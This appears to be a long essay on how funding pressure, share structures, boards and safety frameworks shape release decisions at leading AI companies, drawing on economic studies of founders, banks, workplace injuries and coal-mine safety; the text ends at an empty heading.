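OpenAI still needs a lot of money. *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites reported net losses of $38.5 billion in 2025 and $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Net losses can include non-cash charges, so these figures may not show how much OpenAI spent. Still, a company that loses money must get funding from elsewhere, and Altman said OpenAI would need "lots of capital."

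A private company also has to satisfy its employees. They can't sell their shares on an exchange, so companies arrange *tender offers*, in which investors buy shares from existing holders at a set price. OpenAI was working on one in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*. If a laboratory's valuation falls before such a sale, staff receive less money than they hoped, and rivals may find them easier to recruit. Altman has to worry about this even if he still owns no equity.

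Preparing for a listing brings its own deadlines. OpenAI announced its confidential filing a week after Anthropic announced its own and days before SpaceX was due to list. All three wanted money from many of the same investors. Axios cited reports that OpenAI had missed internal revenue targets and that Altman and his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, disagreed about when to list. A private company can miss such a target without an immediate fall in its share price, but investors may take the miss into account in the next funding round.

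OpenAI said in its June statement that a listing might take a while because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company," but it didn't specify them. Altman had been blunter in December 2025: "Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%." He thought being listed would be "really annoying" in some ways, although he liked letting the public share in the company's growth. He also expected OpenAI to exceed the legal limits on how many shareholders a company can have before it must report publicly.

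### Being in a hurry without being short-sighted

OpenAI reacts quickly to competitors even though it is private. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red," an eight-week push to improve OpenAI's products. He expected to do this "once, maybe twice a year, for a long time." At eight weeks each, that would put the company in emergency mode for up to 16 weeks a year.

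To make room for the push, OpenAI postponed work on advertising and online shopping, which could both have brought in revenue. The code red gave up near-term income to protect OpenAI's long-term position, which is almost the opposite of short-termism as economists define it. But an eight-week deadline can leave less time for safety testing whether it is meant to protect next quarter's earnings or the next decade's market share.

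Theories of short-termism are of limited use in explaining decisions about AI safety, because patience does not remove the fear of losing a race. A founder-owner who cares only about the company's value in 2040 may still rush out a model in 2026 if he thinks the company that leads early will keep its customers. Patience does make a leader more willing to pay for research that takes years, including safety research.

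### What happens when investors are disappointed

| Company | When it has to satisfy investors | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Quarterly results | The share price falls, but profits from Search can still pay for much of its AI work |
| Microsoft | Quarterly results | The share price falls, but profits from Office and Azure can still pay for much of its AI work |
| SpaceX | Quarterly results since listing in June 2026 | The share price falls, and raising more money becomes more expensive |
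| Anthropic | Funding rounds until November 2026, quarterly results since | The share price falls, employees' stock loses value, and raising more money becomes more expensive |
| OpenAI | Funding rounds, tender offers and preparation for a listing | It may have to accept a lower valuation, agree to stricter terms or buy less computing power |

Alphabet and Microsoft have to report results every quarter, but they can survive a bad reaction from investors more easily than a laboratory that depends on funding rounds. Microsoft lost 10% of its value in a day and kept investing. A laboratory that failed to complete a round might have to cancel a training run. In this respect, the employed leaders can be more patient than most of the founders, as long as their chief executives keep funding them.

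That advantage could shrink. Alphabet can borrow cheaply, and its cash flow is larger than its net profit, but it has less money to spare than it used to because it plans to spend more than its annual profit on AI. If it relies more on outside money, it will have to care more about what investors think this year.

Anthropic raised about $79 billion by selling new shares in November, which should let it go without another large funding round for some time. It now reports quarterly, but it depends less on investors' immediate approval than it did in the spring. If it spends the money on computing power as quickly as its rivals do, Amodei could soon have to satisfy investors every quarter and also ask them for more money.

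## Who can overrule, reassign or dismiss the leader

Investors put pressure on an AI leader through whoever has authority over that leader. Hassabis and Suleyman have both worked for people who could, and sometimes did, overrule them or change their jobs. Nobody has that power over Musk. Amodei and Altman each answer to a board that could dismiss them, although when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he was back within five days.

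### Alphabet: two founders above an employed chief executive

Pichai can overrule Kavukcuoglu on any Gemini release, as he could Hassabis before August 2026. Pichai answers to a board of ten directors, seven of them independent. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, chairs it. Shareholders elect every director each year and can remove one without giving a reason, according to Alphabet.

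In practice, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control those elections. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one. In April 2026 Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin had 25.3%. Their combined 52.7% lets them choose the board and defeat any shareholder proposal, although they own only about 6% to 12% of the company, depending on how many non-voting shares they have kept. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide.

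Pichai holds about one in 62,000 of Alphabet's shareholder votes. His stock awards carry no votes, so good results increase his wealth but don't make him harder to dismiss.

Page, Brin and Pichai also form the board's Executive Committee, which can act on major strategic questions but did not meet in 2025. The founders have other ways to influence the company. Brin returned to work on Gemini in 2023. In February 2025, according to the New York Times, he told the staff building it in a memo that the final race to artificial general intelligence had begun and that working 60 hours a week was most productive. Few employees would ignore such a memo, even though Brin was not their manager, because he held a quarter of the votes.

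At Alphabet's June 2026 annual meeting, some shareholders proposed equal votes for every share, and others proposed changes to how the board oversees AI. The board opposed both, arguing that the share structure gives the company "strategic flexibility" and that the full board already oversees the risks of AI. Page and Brin had enough votes to defeat both proposals alone.

### Microsoft: shareholders with one vote per share

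Suleyman reports to Nadella, who also chairs the board. Microsoft has one class of stock with one vote per share, and no founder holds a controlling block. Directors need a majority of the votes cast to be elected, so shareholders could remove Nadella from the board.

Microsoft's shareholders have shown no sign of wanting to remove Nadella. At the December 2025 meeting, they re-elected him to the board with 93.46% of the vote and rejected all six shareholder proposals, according to Microsoft (2025). A request for a report on how the company oversees its use of data in AI won 13.36%, and a request for a report on whether its human rights checks work won 26.34%.

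The human rights proposal was on the ballot again for 8 December 2026. It asks Microsoft to assess whether customers such as armed forces misuse its AI and cloud services, but even a majority vote would only have asked the company for a report. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) put the sponsors' combined holding at more than $300 million, almost four times the previous year's figure. That is still less than 0.01% of Microsoft.

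Dispersed shareholders have more power when a professional investor organizes them. In 2013 the investment firm ValueAct pressed Microsoft for changes. It owned about 0.8% of the company, while the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, owned about 4%. Ballmer announced his retirement that August, and a week later Microsoft agreed to offer ValueAct a board seat. However, investors like ValueAct usually want higher returns, so they are more likely to push an AI leader to cut spending or increase sales than to extend testing.

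Suleyman is also losing a former business partner on the board, Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection with him. Microsoft has nominated John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, as a new director. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reported that the changes would reduce the board from 13 members to 12. Whether Hoffman ever helped Suleyman in a dispute with Nadella is unknown.

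### What the safety frameworks say about who decides

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal committees decide whether Google can release a potentially dangerous model. The February 2025 version requires staff to prepare a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, when a model reaches a level of ability that could make it dangerous. Google can generally release the model only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The framework names the AGI Safety Council as one such body. Its leader is Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman. The committees give a cautious laboratory head some support, but their members are employees who ultimately work for Pichai.

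Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for AI governance "or their delegates." Suleyman was not an executive officer in July 2026, so he could make that decision only if one of them delegated it to him. Microsoft also promised to pause a model's development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

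OpenAI and Anthropic give more of the decision to the person at the top:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) leaves it to the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints, after advice from an internal safety group. The board can reverse the decision.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its May 2025 version, gave it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post then held by another founder, Jared Kaplan. They had to inform the board and the company's trust.

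Musk's xAI promised in August 2025 to appoint a "risk owner" for each main type of danger, such as cyberattacks, but a risk owner who wanted to stop a release would still work for Musk.

Employed AI leaders have less formal authority over a release than Altman or Amodei. They can recommend delaying it, but someone else decides whether to do so.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's authority from the start. When they sold the company in 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology. The following year, as Google reorganized into Alphabet, the founders began negotiating for more independence.

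Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had wanted a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In 2017 they told staff about a plan to separate from Google, with Alphabet continuing to pay for the research. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks about separating were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

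DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. They had sold their shares and the votes that came with them, and DeepMind could not pay for its research without Alphabet. They could have threatened to resign together, but Google would have kept the company's code, computers and contracts. Founders who hope to keep control of an AI company's safety decisions after selling it need to secure it in the terms of the sale, while the buyer still needs their signatures.

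Alphabet had good commercial reasons to keep a laboratory it was paying for, so Google's refusal to let DeepMind become independent does not show that it would have overruled DeepMind on safety. An independent DeepMind might also have had to raise money from less patient investors.

DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Alphabet's other main AI laboratory, gave Hassabis more researchers, more computing power and control of Gemini. It also made him responsible for a product that Google urgently needed, which left him with much less independence than he would have had under the structure he had asked for.

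### Suleyman's changes of role

Suleyman has lost responsibilities at both Google and Microsoft. He went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019. The Wall Street Journal later reported that DeepMind had taken away most of his management duties after complaints about how he treated staff. He apologized and accepted that he had driven people too hard. He then moved to Google to work on AI products and policy, and left in 2022 to start Inflection.

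Microsoft put Mustafa Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products, including Copilot and the Bing search engine, in 2024. Chief executive Satya Nadella took Copilot away from him in March 2026, and by August the Superintelligence team also had its own leader.

These changes show how easily an employer can reassign even a famous founder, though none is known to have followed a dispute over a model's safety. Reassignment is also less disruptive than dismissal, because the leader keeps a title and unvested stock and so has a reason to stay. An employed leader who delays too many models might lose some responsibilities long before anyone considers firing them.

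Hassabis's move in August is harder to interpret, because an outsider can't tell how much choice he had.

### Founders with special votes

SpaceX created two classes of stock before its June 2026 listing and gave Musk super-voting shares. If each of his shares carries ten votes, like Page's, and everyone else's shares carry one, his 43% of the company gives him about 88% of the votes. With two votes a share, he would still have about 60%. SpaceX's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them.

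Mira Murati has a similar advantage at Thinking Machines Lab. Press accounts in 2025 said that her vote on the board counts for one more than the votes of all the other directors combined.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. New shares, such as those Anthropic sold in November, can't reduce that percentage.

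Amodei needs the support of three of the other six founders to use this vote. One of them is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

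The founders together own about 9% of Anthropic on a fully diluted basis. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave them with less than 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. They would then bear less than two cents of each dollar the company lost, which would worsen the agency problem for other shareholders.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to prevent the founders and investors from putting profit ahead of the company's mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, described a group of experts who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and now elect and remove the majority of directors through a single Class T share. The founders' votes decide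 the remaining seats.

The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, so the trust could in principle remove Amodei by choosing directors who wanted him gone. That makes him easier to dismiss than Musk. But the trust might not win a serious dispute, for three reasons.

Anthropic's trust has not always filled its board seats. In October 2026 it had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The trust would have had to fill the vacancy before its directors could outvote Amodei and the other two shareholder-chosen directors.

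Other people may also be able to overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the listing that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could end it. Since then, Anthropic has created Class E stock, which gives its employees votes on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. A founder who is popular with staff therefore has some protection against the trust.

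The trustees also lack direct control over models. They can advise the company and replace directors, but they do not approve each release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported that the trust can stop some company decisions. However, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies it any authority over daily management or strategy.

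The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may be better at spotting a badly run company than at judging whether a particular model is dangerous. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

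Anthropic's public shareholders have very little say in whether its leader is overruled, reassigned or dismissed. The company warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting stock, so Google has a financial stake in Anthropic but no vote on who runs it.

### The removal and return of Altman

In November 2023, a six-member nonprofit board that included Altman controlled OpenAI. The board's legal duty was to the organization's mission, and investors could not elect or remove its directors. Altman had no equity and no special votes.

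On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no details. By Monday Nadella had offered to hire Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman to lead a new AI team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft's chief technology officer said the company would match their pay.

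OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Altman did not need votes because he could take most of the company with him. Employees had personal reasons to support him, and also financial ones, because his dismissal put at risk a planned tender offer for their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer of jobs let them leave without losing their salaries, and the board's refusal to explain its decision gave them little reason to stay.

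The board might have won if it had explained its reasons and had a successor ready. At times during those days, prediction markets put Altman's chance of a quick return below 50%.

It is also unclear whether the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. But a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board found a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal.

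OpenAI's board has more formal power over models today. Under the October 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But a critic quoted by Fortune expected OpenAI to ask the state attorneys general to change that agreement if it hindered a stock market listing.

| Company | Who has the most votes | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
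|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page (27.4%) and Brin (25.3%) | The board, which Page and Brin together can replace |
| Microsoft | No one has a controlling block | The board, which Nadella chairs |
| SpaceX | Musk | The board, which Musk can replace |
| Anthropic | The seven founders jointly (50.1%) | The board; the trust elects most of it |
| OpenAI | The foundation, in choosing directors | The board, though its 2023 attempt failed |
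| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati, on the board | In effect, only Murati |

### Overruled when cautious, stopped when reckless

A boss can make an employed leader either safer or more dangerous. Nadella could stop Suleyman from releasing a model too early, but he could also order him to release one that Suleyman wanted to hold back. Musk's votes protect him both from investors who want faster growth and from critics who want more testing. The effect on safety depends on who is right, and the person with more authority isn't always more careful.

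Having several people check a decision can still help. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organizations where every level must approve a project with those where any one unit can approve it. Requiring more approvals stops more bad projects, but also more good ones.

Suppose a laboratory head and a chief executive each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models and wrongly reject 20% of safe ones. If either can block a release and their mistakes are independent, the company releases 4% of dangerous models but holds back 36% of safe ones. A founder with the same error rates, deciding alone, would release 20% of dangerous models and hold back 20% of safe ones.

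This benefit disappears if the chief executive can override the laboratory head's refusal. The company then releases 20% of dangerous models, as the founder does, unless the laboratory head changes the chief executive's mind. The benefit depends on whether a refusal from below is binding, so the committees in Google DeepMind's framework could be more important than the number of managers above the laboratory.

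The independence of whoever can overrule the leader also matters, because two people who read the same test results and fear the same competitor will often make the same mistake. An outside board may protect against this better than another executive, if its members understand enough to disagree.

### The threat to resign

An employed leader who loses an argument can threaten to leave. The threat is credible only if the leader is willing to carry it out, and it works only if the company would rather give way than find a replacement.

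Unvested stock makes leaving more expensive, by an amount that depends on where the leader goes. Suppose a laboratory head would forfeit $100 million of stock by resigning. If a rival offers $80 million of its own stock to compensate, moving there costs $20 million. Leaving to work for a charity, advise a government or speak publicly about the risks of AI costs the full $100 million. Unvested stock may therefore do little to stop an AI leader from joining a competitor, but strongly discourage them from leaving AI development altogether.

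Most of Suleyman's ten-year package has probably yet to vest. A threat to resign would be more believable from someone whose stock had nearly all vested, or who was rich enough not to care about losing the rest.

Vested stock is usually safe in a listed company, but this was less certain at OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the policy and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

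How much a company risks by losing a leader depends on whether other employees would follow. Altman was able to return to OpenAI because almost all its employees were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Hassabis might have had similar support at Google DeepMind, but he never tested it publicly. He has been easier to replace in daily management since August, because Kavukcuoglu already does that job.

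Resignation can also make a company less careful, since the person who objected has left. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic. They gained control over their own safety decisions, but they lost their influence over those at OpenAI and created another competitor for the company.

### A three-month delay, level by level

Suppose the head of Google DeepMind wants three more months to test a Gemini model, and Pichai wants to release it now. The argument could go through five levels:

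1. The internal safety committee reviews the case. If it finds the safety case inadequate, the framework requires Google to wait, and the laboratory head gets the delay without having to persuade Pichai. If it finds the case adequate, the laboratory head has only a personal judgment to rely on.
2. Pichai can order the release. He might also offer a compromise, such as six more weeks or a limited release to trusted customers. If the disagreements continue, he can give the job to someone else.
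3. The board can overrule Pichai. But the laboratory head is not a director, and going to the board without Pichai's support would be a serious breach between them. The board met eight times in 2025, so it might have only one or two regular meetings before the three months were over.
4. Page and Brin could persuade Pichai privately. Their formal power is to replace directors, which would be an extreme response to a dispute about one model.
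5. The laboratory head can resign. Pichai would then have to weigh the cost of the delay, which is small compared with Alphabet's profits, against losing the leader and perhaps part of the team.

An appeal at Microsoft would follow a similar path, but in a dispute with Satya Nadella, Suleyman would be appealing to a board that Nadella chairs. Microsoft's shareholders meet once a year, which is not often enough to settle a three-month dispute.

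If a head of research and Amodei had the same disagreement at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would have had a say under the 2025 policy, and directors chosen by the trust could also intervene. At OpenAI, the foundation's safety committee could stop the release even if Altman wanted it. At SpaceX, the head of AI would have to persuade Musk.

If the laboratory head wants to release the Gemini model and Pichai wants a three-month delay, Pichai can impose the delay himself, without a committee, a board meeting or a vote. A cautious chief executive can therefore slow a laboratory much more easily than a cautious laboratory head can slow the company.

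## What other industries show about managers, founders and risk

A leader's authority over releases affects safety only if founders and employed leaders would use it differently. There are too few AI companies to test this statistically, but economists have compared founders with hired managers, and private companies with listed ones, across thousands of companies in other industries.

Some of these studies measure risk to the company, which shareholders bear. Others measure external harm, such as pollution. Injuries to workers also count as external harm here, because employers rarely pay their full cost. A leader can take big risks with shareholders' money and still run a safe factory, so evidence about one kind of risk is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

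### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Founders differ from hired managers in many ways besides owning more shares. They tend to run younger companies, often in technology, and such companies spend heavily on research whoever leads them. Publicly listed companies also differ from private ones. Economists call this the *selection problem*. When leaders and companies sort themselves into groups, a difference between the groups may come from the factors that caused the sorting.

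Simple comparisons between founders and their successors can make founders look worse than they are. *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2009) found that good performance made founders less likely to remain chief executive, so their successors get credit for companies that were already thriving.

Researchers have four main ways of dealing with selection:

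| Design | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Follow the same company as its leader or owner changes | Something else may change at the same time |
| Difference in differences | Subtract the change at similar companies that the event did not affect | The two groups might have drifted apart anyway |
| Instrumental variable | Use a fact that affects who leads the company but has no other effect on its results, such as whether its founders have died | The fact may affect results in some other way |
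| Outside shock | Use a law or order that changed ownership or control for unrelated reasons | The law may have changed less than it seemed to |

### Founders invest more

Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large listed US companies from 1992 to 2002. A founder was chief executive of 361 of them for at least part of that time. The median founder owned 6.7% of the company, compared with 0.4% for other chief executives. Shares in founder-led companies were also more volatile, with a median volatility of 46% against 34%.

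To reduce selection bias, Fahlenbrach compared founders with their successors at the same company. The sample included 123 founders who handed over to a non-founder. Under the founder, a company spent an additional 1.2% or so of its assets on research and development each year, equal to 22% of the average research budget. Capital spending was 38% higher, though that estimate was less certain.

He also used as instruments whether a company bore its founder's name when it listed and whether it dated from before 1940, in which case its founders were probably dead. These produced much larger effects, but they are less convincing than the comparison with successors. The largest implied that having a founder in charge roughly doubles the average research budget, which is hard to believe. Old companies may also spend less on research simply because they are old, and his estimates of research spending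 did not adjust for a company's age.

The extra spending did not hurt investors in that period. A portfolio of founder-led companies beat its benchmark by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% after adjusting for other characteristics of the companies and their leaders. But these years included the 1990s boom, and Fahlenbrach acknowledged that the same strategies might do badly at other times. Later research is divided. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) cites several papers that found founders harm their companies' performance.

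Owning more shares does not seem to explain why founders spend more on research. The difference remained after Fahlenbrach adjusted for the size of the chief executive's stake, and in two of his three estimates a larger stake was associated with slightly lower research spending. If the same is true in AI, giving Suleyman more Microsoft stock would not make him behave like a founder, and Altman might behave like one even without shares.

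### A large stake can make a manager cautious

In a *hostile takeover*, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and usually replaces them. In the 1980s, many US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Gormley and Matsa (2016), in *Playing it safe?*, used these laws, a change from outside the companies, to study what managers do when their jobs become more secure. They compared companies incorporated in states with these laws to companies in the same industry and location that were incorporated elsewhere.

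Protected managers took fewer risks. According to Gormley and Matsa's 2014 draft, the volatility of their companies' shares fell by about 5%, cash holdings rose 13%, and the number of acquisitions rose 27%. Two-thirds of the extra acquisitions took the company into a new industry, which spreads its risks. Investors disliked the deals, and the buyers' shares fell by an average of 1.2% around the announcements.

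Only companies whose managers owned an above-median share made the extra diversifying deals. This supports the expectation that a leader like Amodei, who has most of his fortune in one company, will be more cautious about risks to that company.

The founders in Fahlenbrach's study also owned large stakes, yet 61% of their acquisitions were in their own industry, compared with 53% for other chief executives. This may be because founders are more comfortable with risk than managers with the same number of shares.

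Other economists have challenged the use of takeover laws as a test, which makes Gormley and Matsa's result less secure than it once looked. Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*, applied newer statistical methods and found little evidence that the laws consistently changed companies' behavior. A company could already defend itself with a *poison pill*, a plan to issue new shares to everyone except the hostile buyer, so the laws may have added little protection. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, took a middle position, arguing that a law's effect depends on a company's existing defenses, the other laws that apply to it and important court decisions.

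So many researchers have studied these laws that some would have found effects by luck. If the laws changed nothing and researchers ran 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 64%. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, corrected for this problem and found that many published results were no longer statistically significant.

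An earlier study by Gormley and Matsa shows why caution that protects a company may not help anyone else. *Managerial Career Concerns & Risk Aversion* (Roberto, 2017) describes their study of more than 2,200 companies whose managers learned that the government had identified a substance used in their manufacturing as a carcinogen. The managers responded by buying other companies. This made future lawsuits less likely to ruin the business, but did nothing for workers who had already breathed in the substance. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Risk Aversion Motivates Executives*, stock options weakened this response because they reward executives for taking risks.

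### Banks and the 2008 crisis

A rare failure at a bank, as at an AI developer, can do enormous damage to outsiders. Laeven and Levine (2009) found in *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* that banks took more risk when their shareholders had more power. They measured that power by the size of the owners' holdings, according to *Bank governance and regulation*, their summary of the work. Large shareholders gain when a gamble succeeds, while lenders and taxpayers bear part of the loss when it fails.

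The same regulation could also reduce risk at some banks and increase it at others, depending on who owned them. The main weakness of this study is selection, since investors who like risk may choose to buy large stakes in risky banks. A powerful outside shareholder also differs from a founder who runs the company.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, asked whether banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' pay and holdings had been more closely aligned with shareholders' interests beforehand. These banks did no better, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Their 2009 working paper reported this for both share returns and accounting returns. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse than others.

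The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis and lost a lot of money, which suggests that most of them did not expect it. A large stake gives leaders a reason to avoid a disaster only if they believe it could happen.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the rival explanation that pay was harmful because it led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at long-term shareholders' expense. A chief executive who lost heavily on the shares he still held in 2008 could have gained overall if he had already made enough from bonuses and earlier share sales. The crisis was also a single event that hit all the banks at once, so it is weak evidence about how incentives work in general.

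Shareholders could lose only what they had invested, but the public's losses had no such limit. Luc Laeven reported that government rescues of financial institutions cost as much as 40.7% of GDP in Ireland.

### Injuries at companies under pressure

Finance executives told Graham and colleagues that they would cut useful spending to meet an earnings target. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether workers are injured more often when companies do this. Their data covered 868 US companies from 2002 to 2011 and included 35,350 annual records from individual workplaces such as stores and factories, according to Metroforensics (2017).

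Caskey and Ozel compared companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies in the first group are more likely to have strained to reach their targets. ISHN's *Study* (2017) reported that their injury and illness rates were roughly 12% higher. Their employees also had heavier workloads, and the companies made unusual cuts to discretionary spending.

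The study used no outside shock, so other explanations are possible. A sudden rise in orders, for example, could both tire workers and lift a company's earnings just above the forecast.

Attention from investors can also make companies safer. Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and were more likely to include safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts. Analysts' close scrutiny may protect workers, but their forecasts may put workers at risk when managers are desperate to meet them.

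If market pressure causes injuries, injuries should become less common when a company leaves the stock market. In a *buyout*, a private equity firm buys all of a company's shares, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially and stayed lower after buyouts of listed US companies. Injuries fell by 11% to 15%, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*.

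The companies also committed fewer safety violations, and most of the job cuts were at less dangerous workplaces, so they did not reduce injuries just by closing dangerous ones. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found no similar fall in injuries when the company was already private before the buyout, which suggests that leaving the stock market caused the fall. But private equity firms choose which companies to buy, and a buyout changes the owner, the debt and often the managers at the same time.

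A workplace can be safer but still worse for employees in other ways. Gornall, Gredil and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Employees Cheer for Private Equity?* that buyouts reduced job satisfaction among low-skilled and long-serving workers, especially when the deal involved a lot of debt.

### Pollution by private and listed companies

*Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive, Forster and Scheinkman, 2020) covers US greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute and to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Companies owned by private equity firms were no different from listed ones.

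These comparisons between different companies adjusted for industry, location and many other characteristics, but selection is still a serious concern. For example, families who keep a company private may care more about their neighbors than families who sell. Shive called this "a very tough question to answer in a general sample of firms," as quoted in Roddel's *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows*.

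Together, these results suggest that private equity owners reduce injuries but not emissions. This may be because injuries cost the owner money in compensation and lost work, while greenhouse gas emissions cost the owner little or nothing. That would fit the earlier argument that a large stake increases an owner's exposure only to harms that affect the company's value.

### Coal mines that changed owners

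Coal mining provides some of the most detailed evidence because US regulators inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety got worse when listed companies took over mines, especially where the previous private owner had strong local ties.

Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, extended this work to 5,332 mines, with production records from 1983 to 2022 and safety records from 1994. They followed each mine as its owner went public, went private or sold it to another company. Under a listed owner, a mine produced about 11% more coal per hour of work and had 33% more safety violations. The violations most likely to cause an accident rose by 45%. Both changes began in the year of the transition and were still visible five years later.

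Their explanation does not depend on short-termism. It starts from the agency problem and goes as follows:

1. A mine's owners can't see whether its manager is working hard, so they either monitor the manager closely or pay for results.
2. High output is the best evidence of hard work, so a bonus paid only for high output is the cheapest way to motivate the manager.
3. The manager can also earn that bonus by running the mine too hard, for example by skipping maintenance shifts.
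4. Paying the same for moderate and high output would remove this temptation, but it costs the owners more.
5. When shares pass from one large owner to many small ones, monitoring becomes harder, so the owners rely more on bonuses.

Suppose the bonus for high output costs the owners $6 million and the safer contract costs $8 million. If running the mine too hard costs the owners $1.5 million in fines and lawsuits, net of the gain from extra coal, they still save $500,000 by choosing the bonus. The harm to miners could be $20 million without changing that decision. Close monitoring makes both contracts cheaper because the manager has less to gain from slacking. If it halves their costs to $3 million and $4 million, the bonus saves only $1 million, which is less than the $1.5 million loss, so the owners prefer the safer contract.

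The details of the data fit this account. The increases occurred only at companies whose directors and officers held less than 25% of the shares after listing. Production and serious violations rose only at companies that paid their chief executive a bonus. The increases were smaller where the board was more independent or miners belonged to a strong union.

A listing also brings in money and new shareholders, so Chen and Wittry looked for a change in shareholders that came from outside the companies. In 2015, political decisions in California and Norway required two large public funds, CalPERS and Norges Bank Investment Management, to sell their shares in producers of thermal coal, which power stations burn. The funds could keep their shares in producers of metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use. Climate change, not mine safety, prompted the decisions. Both funds had long pressed companies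 on pay and board membership.

After 2015, production and violations rose at listed thermal coal companies but not at listed metallurgical ones. The profit targets for thermal coal executives' bonuses also rose by about 60% relative to those at metallurgical companies. However, the pay data covered only 22 companies. The two funds together had also owned an average of only about 1% of each listed coal company, so it is surprising that their departure could have so large an effect.

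### What carries over to AI

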